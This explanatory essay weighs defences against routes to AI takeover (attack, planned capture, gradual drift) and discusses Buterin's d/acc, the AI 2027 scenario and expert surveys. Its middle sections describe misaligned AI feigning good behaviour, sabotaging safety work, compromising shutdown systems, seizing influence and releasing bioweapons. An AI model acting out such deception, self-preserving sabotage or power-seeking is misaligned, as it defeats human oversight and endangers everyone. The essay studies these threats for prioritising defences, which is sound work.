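# Weighting AI takeover defences by how likely each route to takeover is

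## Defensive acceleration and the routes to AI takeover

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a programme for speeding up inventions that make people harder to attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims. Its supporters want these inventions to work without giving more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum, named the programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and revised it in *d/acc* (2025).

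One danger he has in mind is an AI takeover, in which AI systems end up in control of the world and humans cannot get it back. This could happen in several ways, and a defence against one may be useless against another. A funder with a limited budget has to decide which defences to pay for, and that depends partly on how a takeover would probably happen, which nobody knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood, nature and timing, and counts the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open which domains most need defensive technology and which projects within them matter most.

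### What d/acc proposes

Buterin wrote his first essay during a quarrel between effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want all technology to advance faster, and people who want to slow AI down. He sides with the accelerationists on the benefits of technology but thinks that direction matters as well as speed. The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. The last comes from differential technology development, an older idea in effective altruism of promoting technologies that favour defenders and discouraging those that favour attackers.

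He divides defence into the world of atoms and the world of bits. Large-scale physical defence includes anti-missile systems, but he thinks resilient infrastructure deserves more credit, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war, rather than the blast and initial radiation. Small-scale physical defence is biological, and his examples come largely from Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall and pays for open-source vaccines, air filtering, cheap tests and early detection of epidemics.

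Buterin divides digital defence into cyber defence and information defence according to how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where the wrongdoer is clear, such as theft from a digital wallet. It includes hardened operating systems, secure chips in phones, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Information defence covers cases where reasonable people disagree, such as misleading posts or half-honest investment schemes. His favourite example is Community Notes, the feature on Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them. He admits to some "shoehorning" at the edge of this category, because tools such as pol.is, which helps divided communities find points of agreement, do not defend against anybody.

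Vitalik Buterin's argument that defence favours decentralization is partly historical. He credits Switzerland's mountains as well as its politics for its strong cantons and frequent referendums. He makes the same point about the highland societies of Zomia in Southeast Asia, and treats the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. He reasons that people who can easily defend themselves do not need a strong protector. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest. He does not systematically compare easily defended and poorly defended societies, so the link is best taken as a plausible conjecture.

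The 2025 essay also supports the combination by describing what goes wrong without each part. Decentralized acceleration without defence leaves a world that favours attackers, where catastrophe is a constant risk and someone may pose as protector and stay in power permanently. Defence under central control makes the central authority itself dangerous, and Buterin cites as an example the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid is airborne. Decentralized defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth, and he thinks it cannot last because whoever quietly keeps advancing will pull ahead.

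In the same essay, Buterin responds to the criticism he found most compelling, which came from the AI safety community. The critics argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these protections, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin would begin with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would support a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He regards both measures as temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and he relies on d/acc technologies for a more stable solution. He then describes three ways an AI could take over the world and a defence against each. It could hack computers, which calls for cyber defence; create a "super-plague", which calls for biological defence;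 or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, which calls for information defence.

Buterin also worries about AI outcomes other than takeover. In a 2024 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 per cent, and said he takes seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will produce a totalitarian world government. He also argues that d/acc makes sense even if worries about AI turn out to be largely unfounded. Better air filters, for example, would help in an ordinary flu season. Much of the case for d/acc would therefore hold even if it turned out to be poorly targeted at takeover.

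### What counts as a takeover

A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive control over the world and humans cannot win it back. That is narrower than most definitions of "loss of control", the more common term in policy documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A single uncontrollable model in one company could fit that description. The 2026 international report uses a stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes. In it, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In a takeover, regaining control is impossible, though humans might survive with no say in anything. Buterin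 also fears that a small group of people could use AI to seize power, but that would not be a takeover in this sense because humans would still be in charge.

The definition covers both slow and sudden takeovers, but some writers use the word differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats "AI takeover" as another name for sudden loss of control. That usage rules out slow takeovers by definition, so the likelihoods of slow and sudden takeovers can't be compared. Defining takeover by its result allows that comparison. Each way of reaching that result is a route, and the routes fall into two broad kinds.

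An attack is a route to takeover in which AI systems work against the people trying to control them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this active loss of control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a typical sequence. Developers train a system whose goals conflict with human interests. It behaves well during and after training because good behaviour keeps it in use until it can gain power. By the time anyone discovers the deception, the system may have copied itself many times and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that such arguments often leave out the physical details. Buterin's trio of hacking, plague and persuasion is one attempt to supply them.

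Gradual capture is a route on which AI systems come to hold economic and institutional power step by step, with no attack. The 2025 international report calls the broader category passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because competitors do so or because they trust the results. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the idea, arguing that humans lose influence once economies, states and cultures no longer depend on their work. No AI system has to plan this, and each firm that hands purchasing decisions to software may be acting sensibly. Kulveit and colleagues expect the end state to be effectively irreversible. It counts as a takeover if power has passed to the AI systems themselves and not just to their owners. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this possibility deserves attention alongside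 the more familiar worry about rich owners.

### The charge against d/acc

One criticism of defensive acceleration (d/acc) is that it puts its effort into vivid dangers with buildable remedies and gives little to gradual capture, which may be how humans would actually lose control. People build defences against what they can picture and know how to fix. A plague or a hack has victims, a date and usually a culprit, and an engineer can say what a filter or a software patch should do. Engineers have very little to work on when an economy slowly stops needing people.

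Buterin's own writing lends this some support. His scheme for the world of bits depends on how easily people can identify the attacker, and gradual capture has no attacker to identify. The three ways he lists for an AI to take over are all hostile acts. He has also written about quadratic funding, which matches donations and rewards projects for having many donors. He reports the common criticism that it becomes a popularity contest in which visible applications win and obscure but essential software gets nothing. If d/acc money flows through such channels, vivid causes would have an advantage. This is a reason to suspect a bias, though confirming it would require checking the record of what d/acc's supporters actually fund.

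Buterin does address the gradual route. In *My techno-optimism* he argues that under any competition, civilizations in which humans play a secondary role would outperform those that insist on human control, leaving humans as something like pets. He adds that spreading power among many superintelligent AIs would not help, since even a stable balance between them would leave humans in the same position. His remedy lies outside the four defensive domains. He wants AI that works as a tool under constant human direction, then brain-computer interfaces, and eventually some merger of human and machine. A defender of d/acc can say that this is its answer to gradual capture. A critic can reply that this remedy is far off, and that the projects nearest to completion protect against attacks.

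It is also unclear whether d/acc has chosen the easy problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered pathogen multiplies faster than researchers can produce a cure, and operators may leave industrial software unpatched for years because they cannot stop the machines. If so, these threats are "easy to build against" only in the sense that people can name something to build.

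The charge contains two claims, and either can be true without the other. The likelihood claim is that gradual capture is a more likely route to takeover than attack. Testing it requires forecasts that compare the two routes using the same definition of takeover and the same time horizon. Kulveit and colleagues call gradual capture a substantial risk, but it could be one and still be less likely than attack, so their paper alone does not establish the likelihood claim.

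The neglect claim is that gradual capture gets too little effort. Testing it means counting money, people and projects, and specifying whose effort the count covers. Kulveit and colleagues observed in January 2025 that discussion of AI risk concentrated on misuse and abrupt takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) still finds the discussion largely occupied with hypothetical systems that can defeat human oversight. Both observations concern what researchers write about, which is weak evidence about what d/acc's funders pay for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the risk of scheming, hostile AI takeover as still much more neglected than it should be. Work on attack and work on gradual capture may both be short of money, in which case the neglect claim requires evidence that gradual capture gets less.

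The complaint that gradual capture gets too little funding fails if that route is already well funded, and may fail if it is very unlikely. Even if gradual capture is both likely and neglected, more money would help only if it could buy some protection, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### A house with three doors

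Suppose a hypothetical household expects a burglar and can afford one new lock. The house has three doors, and a burglar who tries any of them now gets in nine times out of ten. He will probably try the front door, but its frame is rotten and a new lock would barely hold. The cellar door is the easiest to secure, but hardly any burglar tries it.

| Door | Chance that he tries it | Chance that he gets in with a new lock there | Fall in the overall chance of a burglary |
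|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 60% | 85% | 3 percentage points |
| Back | 30% | 40% | 15 percentage points |
| Cellar | 10% | 10% | 8 percentage points |

The last column multiplies the chance that he tries a door by how much a lock lowers his chance of getting through it. For the back door that is 30 per cent of a 50-point drop, or 15 points, which makes it the best door to lock. Locking the front door, which he is most likely to try, gains only 3 points, and locking the cellar, which is easiest to secure, gains 8.

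The best purchase also depends on how much each lock can be improved. Suppose a carpenter can mend the front frame within the same budget, so that the burglar gets through a locked front door only 60 per cent of the time. Locking the front door is then worth 18 points and becomes the best buy, even though the odds of his trying it are unchanged. Research into remedies for gradual capture could change priorities in the same way. If the frame is not mended and the burglar can see that the back door is locked, he will go to the front, where his chance is still 90 per cent, and the 15 points disappear. The analogy fits gradual capture less well, because that is more like residents handing out copies of their keys, each time for a good reason, which better locks would not prevent.

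The same logic applies to judging a set of defences against takeover, though the numbers are harder to estimate. The first step is to list routes that do not overlap, so that nobody counts one danger twice. Experts then estimate how likely each route is. Each defence gets a score that combines the likelihood of its route with an estimate of how much spending on the defence would lower the chance that the route succeeds. Because experts disagree about the likelihoods, a funder also needs a rule for dividing a budget among defences without an agreed set of odds. The division has to allow for an attacker that sees which routes are defended and picks another. The result can then be compared with what d/acc's supporters are building.

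## Listing the routes so that they can be weighted

The likelihood weight of a route is the chance that a takeover attempt or drift, if one occurs, takes that route. Before anyone can weight a list of routes, every possible takeover must belong to exactly one of them, or the weights won't add up to 1. In the example of the house with three doors, the burglar's chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent add up to 100 because he tries exactly one door.

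When routes on the list overlap, some takeovers are counted twice. If one route is "hacking" and another is "attacks on the power grid", a takeover that starts when an AI hacks the grid belongs to both. A funder who adds up the weights will then overrate any defence against that kind of takeover.

Entries also need a similar level of detail. A forecaster with no strong opinion might spread the weight evenly, so on a list with two entries, attack and gradual capture, each gets 50 per cent. If someone divides attack into hacking, plague and persuasion, the same forecaster gives gradual capture 25 per cent, without having learned anything about it. One way to avoid this is to weight the broad entries first and then divide each weight among its parts, so that hacking, plague and persuasion share the 50 per cent given to attack.

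Nobody can think of every route, so the list needs an "other" entry. Without one, forecasters have to give the probability of routes they have not imagined to the routes they have heard of.

All the entries must also lead to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent human disempowerment, while noting that they may overlap. If terrorists used AI to design a plague that killed everyone, humanity would be extinct without any AI having taken control. That is a route to extinction but not to takeover, so it does not belong on a list of takeover routes.

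### A worked list from 2021

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to weight such a list (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. The list contained five scenarios, chosen because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions, and a catch-all for any others.

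| Entry | What happens | Is it a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, in place of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Only if humans lose decisive control |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence | Yes, if AI systems end up in control |
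| War | Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI | No |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe | Not usually |
| Other | Anything else | It depends |

The first name comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Clarke and his co-authors later thought that using the book's title for one scenario was a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios. "What failure looks like" is a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

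The descriptions rule out some overlaps. The one for part 1 of Christiano's essay excludes any case in which part 2 or the "Superintelligence" scenario also occurs, and the one for misuse excludes misuse in a war that AI brought about. But "Superintelligence" differs from part 2 only in the number of AIs and the speed of events, and AIs are hard to count when one model runs as thousands of copies. Deliberately building a hostile AI would fit both misuse and "Superintelligence".

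The exclusions also lower the weight on part 1. Suppose AIs chasing measurable goals slowly weaken a country's institutions, and influence-seeking AIs then take over. Under the survey's wording, the whole case counts towards part 2. The weight on part 1 is therefore the chance that slow erosion does the damage alone, which is lower than the chance that it contributes. A funder who used that weight to judge how much slow erosion matters would underrate it.

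In the comments, Maxime Riché tried to turn the survey into priorities by matching each scenario to a field of work. He estimated that improving cooperation was only half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Clarke replied that the respondents had been very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that some kinds of cooperation would make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riché answered that the three scenarios in which AIs are the danger did not seem to overlap much with the two in which humans are. He may well be right, but comparing sudden with gradual takeover means comparing scenarios within the first three, where the boundaries are weakest.

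The survey also shows why a list of scenarios needs an "other" category. Apart from "Superintelligence", almost all the scenarios had become prominent only in roughly the previous four years, so a list from 2015 would probably have missed them. Some respondents described further scenarios in their comments, most of which nobody had written up publicly. The median respondent gave "other" 20 per cent, more than any scenario on the list.

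### How gradual capture would work

Part 1 of Christiano's essay is the closest of the five scenarios to gradual capture, but the survey covered it in only one sentence. Kulveit and colleagues set out a fuller mechanism. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to work. That need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

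Most people earn money by working and spend it on what other people make. Consumer spending is around 70 per cent of United States GDP, and labour's share of GDP has been around 60 per cent for over a century. A café can reliably supply coffee without anyone from farmer to barista having to care about the customer, because each of them wants to be paid. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people stop earning wages, and what they want to buy has less effect on what firms produce.

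Several pressures push in that direction. A firm that keeps humans in charge of investment and supplies may lose to one that lets software decide. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for human workers, while AI systems bring few such costs. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the machines more necessary. Wages may give no early warning, since in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

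The argument about culture treats ideas as spreading from person to person. An ideology can harm its followers, but one that ruins its community tends to disappear when the community fails. AI systems that write, recommend and consume material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. A small early example is "Sydney", an unstable personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm.

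Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and citizens have gained rights partly for that reason. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. They are the nearest existing parallel to a state funded by taxes from AI companies. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the people it recruits them from risks a revolt. Automated police and armies would weaken both restraints.

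These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to correct one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for money but lose their leverage over it, because it no longer needs them. If the state controls AI-made culture to protect voters, it gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more power instead lets AI's effects on culture influence the state more.

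Each step in this sequence needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it as a transfer of authority, then an erosion of human influence, then the loss of any realistic way to restore that influence. Evidence that people delegate decisions to AI does not show that the later steps will follow, since people may keep the right to overrule or replace the AI. The historical cases that Kulveit and colleagues use give the strongest support for the erosion of ordinary people's influence, but in an oil state or a tobacco lobby, power goes to other people rather than to AI.

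It is harder to show that power would pass from the owners of AI to the AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour will be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise closely. They also cite the point that owning capital may not preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy lost power this way in the industrial revolution, but they lost it to other humans. If shareholders can still dismiss the AI that runs their company, the result is a concentration of human power, not a takeover. A forecaster who is convinced that owners would gain power still needs to estimate separately how likely that power is to pass to AI systems.

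### Whether people would resist

The main published objection is that people would not stand by while this happened. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds the account by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In his reading, both accounts treat the public as onlookers and assume that feedback always makes the danger worse.

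Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI, and the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. His "social singularity" is the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI provokes enough political reaction to change how AI develops. He offers the historical cases as illustrations and concedes that the Luddites and Swing rioters had little lasting direct effect, so they are better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds.

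Kulveit and colleagues already give part of the reply in their 2025 paper. They consider whether economies, states and cultures would correct one another, and argue that the correction may fail or backfire. They also believe that intervention is still possible, so they are not determinists. Their best answer on resistance, which draws on work by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is that a group can refuse to compete for a while, but rivals who do compete may still shape the overall result. The same argument applies to differences between countries, because a government that holds back may lose ground to one that does not.

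Their other answer is that a state with AI surveillance and automated police could stop unrest before it grew. This works only after the state has automated its police. Workers who lose their jobs before then would face human officers, who can refuse orders. The disagreement depends largely on whether mass anger comes before or after governments stop needing human police and soldiers, which neither paper settles.

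Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public did. His objection therefore bears less on whether a drift would begin than on whether it would be completed. A forecaster who accepts it should mainly lower the chance of completion, and has less reason to change the weight on the route, which reflects the chance that a drift begins.

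### Alternatives and steps

Two dangers on a list may be alternatives, so that only one of them happens, or steps, so that one follows the other. The arithmetic differs. If A and B are exclusive alternatives, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their chances:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

If B can only follow A, the chance that both happen is a product:

P(A and then B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

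Suppose two alternative routes each have a 10 per cent chance of ending in takeover. Halving one of those chances cuts the total from 20 per cent to 15. Suppose instead that takeover requires an AI to gain influence over a government, which has a 40 per cent chance, and then to disable the military, which has a 50 per cent chance once it has that influence. The total is again 20 per cent, but halving the chance of either step cuts it to 10. A defence against an early step can therefore do as much as a defence against a later one, even if the early step comes years before and attracts less attention.

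The second probability has to be the chance of B after A has happened. Disabling a military may be nearly impossible for an AI that has no access to it, and fairly easy for one that runs its logistics. Someone who estimates the two steps as if they were independent will get too low a figure.

The rule about halving also assumes that the step is essential and that a defence at one step leaves the chances at the others unchanged. If an AI that fails to disable the military can cut off the military's money instead, better protection for the military reduces the risk by less than the formula suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, but that the overall risk also depends on the other routes and on weaknesses they share.

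Buterin describes hacking, plague and persuasion as three ways an AI could take over. They could be alternatives, but they could equally be steps in one takeover, in which an AI persuades people to trust it, breaks into the systems that might stop it and then releases a disease. If they are steps, they should not have separate weights that are added together.

### The race ending of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast with two endings, in April 2025. In the "race" ending, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Anyone sorting takeovers by weapon would classify this one as biological.

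The trouble starts almost three years earlier at OpenBrain, a fictional American company that relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. In September 2027 its staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work. In October a whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

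In AI 2027, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5 by December 2027. It could attempt a coup, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it gives useful advice, trades favours and gathers influence. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 has no power to hypnotise people, and AI 2027 claims the story would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

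Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the armed forces in 2028, and by the end of the year the special economic zones it directs are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace agreement and replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of both. Many people live comfortably on a basic income. Consensus-1 releases bioweapons in 2030, when the robot economy needs the remaining land. The shorter summary of AI 2027 also puts the capture of the US government before the robot build-up.

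The dates are the least important part of this. AI Futures explains in a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, that 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median forecast. The team expects many of the same dynamics in 2030 or 2035, provided AI improves quickly once it begins to speed up its own development.

The order of events changes the weights. Suppose a forecaster thinks that stories like this one make up 30 per cent of takeovers, and that plagues released by an AI without any earlier capture make up another 10 per cent. Sorting takeovers by weapon gives biology 40 per cent. Sorting them by the moment when humans could no longer recover control gives capture 30 per cent and biology 10. The second method fits the definition of takeover, which is complete once humans cannot win back control. In the race ending, that point comes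 about two and a half years before anyone falls ill.

Air filters and vaccines might still save lives after a capture, so a funder who wanted to prevent extinction could reasonably count the plague as a separate, final step and pay to make it harder. But these defences would do little to prevent the takeover itself. They might also fail against the plague, because they assume, as Buterin acknowledges in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), that the AI does not already control local security, computer systems and information.

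The text presents this scenario as one of many possible futures, and compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario shows that an attack can be the last step of a capture, but it isn't evidence of how often this would happen.

### Chosen routes and unchosen drift

Agent-5 seeks power on purpose. In the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people and institutions follow their own incentives, and the AI systems may do exactly what each user asks. Both routes can leave humans with formal authority and no real control, but they call for different evidence. Tests of whether a model deceives its developers help to estimate the likelihood of a deliberate takeover. The likelihood of drift depends on how much decision-making firms and governments hand over, and whether they can take it back. Drift should therefore not get less weight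 because a model passed every test for deception.

An AI could choose a route to takeover without any hostility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a single AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could still find it rational to reduce human authority to a formality, because human override is a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal. The argument doesn't require competition between AIs, so it describes a separate route to the end state that Kulveit and colleagues expect from competition. Because it is derived from assumptions, it supports listing the route but offers little help in weighting it.

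Drift and planned capture can also mix. In the AI 2027 summary, Agent-5 has little difficulty getting people to use it everywhere, because they already wanted to. A workable test is whether humans would have lost control even if no AI had tried to take it. If so, the case counts as drift, and otherwise as planned capture.

Sorting each case by how humans lost the ability to recover control gives a list whose entries do not overlap:

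| Route | How control passes to AI systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | AI systems take control by force or sabotage from people who still hold it | A plague or mass hacking with no earlier capture |
| Planned capture | AI systems that aim at control obtain it through the trust and positions people give them | The race ending of AI 2027 |
| Drift | AI systems end up in control because people and institutions follow their incentives | Gradual disempowerment |
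| Other | Control passes in some way that the list does not describe | |

War and misuse belong on this list only if they end with AI systems in control, and then the same rule decides where they go. Persuasion, which Buterin names alongside hacking and plague, fits mostly under planned capture.

How planned capture is labelled matters because it fits both broad kinds of takeover. It involves an AI working against its overseers, as in an attack, but it proceeds step by step through institutions, as in gradual capture. Suppose a forecaster gives attack 30 per cent, planned capture 35, drift 20 and other routes 15. Gradual capture leads attack by 55 to 30 if planned capture counts as gradual, but attack leads by 65 to 20 if it counts as attack. A survey that offers only "sudden" and "gradual" could therefore produce either result from the same beliefs, depending on how respondents read the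 words.

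## What experts say about which routes are likely

The criticism of d/acc assumes that forecasters consider gradual capture the most likely route to takeover. Two surveys come closest to testing that assumption. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance weighted the scenarios described above, and in late 2025, 272 experts rated a much wider range of AI risks. Neither group put gradual capture ahead. But neither was asked the question a funder needs answered, so the results are poor evidence that gradual capture is unlikely.

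### The 2021 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers, and 75 responded. The respondents were asked to assume that a catastrophe had happened and estimate the probability of each scenario. Their median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other". They therefore rated Part 1 of "What failure looks like", the scenario closest to gradual capture, about as likely as a sudden takeover by a single AI, and about as likely as a war.

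Although the five scenarios had similar medians, few respondents thought them all about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. But 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less, and 51 per cent did so for at least two. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario.

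Clarke and his co-authors compared this disagreement with complete polarisation, in which the respondents would split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. The average distance from the mean would then have been about 28 points. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, or about a third to two thirds of that.

The respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since their first year in the field, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. They may have done so because they came to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, even if they found a sudden takeover no less plausible.

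### Why the medians are not weights

A funder might be tempted to use the medians as likelihood weights. They don't add up to 100, since the six of them come to between 70 and 82.5 per cent. A simple hypothetical case shows why. Three forecasters each have a different favourite route:

| | Attack | Planned capture | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
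| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Each forecaster in the table thinks one route is very likely, but the medians make all three look unlikely. Scaling the medians up to add to 100 would give each route a third, which none of the forecasters believes. The survey's medians have the same problem. For the three scenarios in which AIs are the danger, they add up to at most 37.5 per cent, but the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50 per cent. The means, which were 15 to 18 per cent for the five scenarios and 25 per cent for "other", avoid this addition problem, but they also hide how respondents split into camps.

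The survey also covered catastrophes other than takeovers. Clarke and his co-authors defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. Clarke's team replied that they had meant to include such cases, but conceded they could not tell whether respondents had read the question that way.

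One could try to fix this by dropping war, misuse and "other" and rescaling the remaining categories to total 100 per cent. Part 1 would then get between 29 and 38 per cent, depending on where its median fell within the published range. The gradual share would be about a third if part 2, in which several influence-seeking AIs fail catastrophically, counts as a sudden takeover, and about two thirds if it counts as gradual. This method also leaves out "other", the largest category, and some of its scenarios could have been takeovers too.

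The 2021 survey's answers are also six years old. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, warns that rapid progress can make surveys invalid within a few years, and notes that the release of ChatGPT changed what AI researchers expected. The survey still shows how divided the field was, but its figures are too old and too ambiguous to base a budget on.

### The 2026 Delphi study

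In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and may change their minds after reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 272 experts they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. Experts qualified with two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The panel included risk managers at financial companies and staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

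The panel considered 24 risks. For each one, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if nobody took additional measures against AI risks. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on the same scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The chance of catastrophic harm is the average number of points experts gave that level.

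In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The table gives both results for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | Share naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 | 26.8% |
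| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 | 23.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 | Not in the top five |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 | Not in the top five |

The top concerns also included disinformation, at 22.1 per cent, and loss of consensus reality, at 21.6 per cent, in which people no longer agree on basic facts because AI feeds each of them a different picture. If the experts had picked three risks at random, 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk, so weapons and cyberattacks were picked about twice as often as chance would predict. But nearly three quarters of the panel did not pick them.

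The intervals show how much the panel's average estimate might have varied with a different group of similar experts, and the true risk could lie outside them. The intervals for power centralization and for weapons and cyberattacks overlap heavily, so the three-point gap between the two estimates is not a reliable basis for ranking them.

The severity ratings are also harder to compare because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. There were 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks, 80 on power centralization and 34 on environmental harm. Different groups therefore rated different risks, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. The question about top concerns does not have this weakness, and it gave a very different result for overreliance on AI, which came 8th among top concerns but 20th by severity.

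That might mean the wider panel worries more about dependence on AI than the severity ratings suggest. Saeri and colleagues propose that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient than their severity deserves, or that the experts may care about something the severity scale does not capture. Their definition of overreliance also covers emotional attachment to chatbots and bad medical advice, so the result is weak evidence about losing control of governments and economies.

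### Misalignment and loss of human agency

The two risks that matter most for takeover are missing from the table. One is misalignment, which Saeri and colleagues describe as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. They report that experts' estimate of its chance of causing catastrophic harm fell by 8 points to 9 per cent when the experts assumed practical precautions, so the estimate without that assumption was about 17 per cent.

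The other is loss of human agency, which covers people delegating important decisions to AI and losing control over their lives. Of the 24 risks, it is the closest to drift. The written results give no figure for it, but its chance without precautions should be above 5 per cent and no more than about 18 per cent. The lower limit follows because every risk kept at least a 5 per cent chance even with precautions. The upper limit follows because loss of human agency was not among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent with precautions, and precautions should have reduced it by no more than 8 points, the smallest of the four largest reductions.

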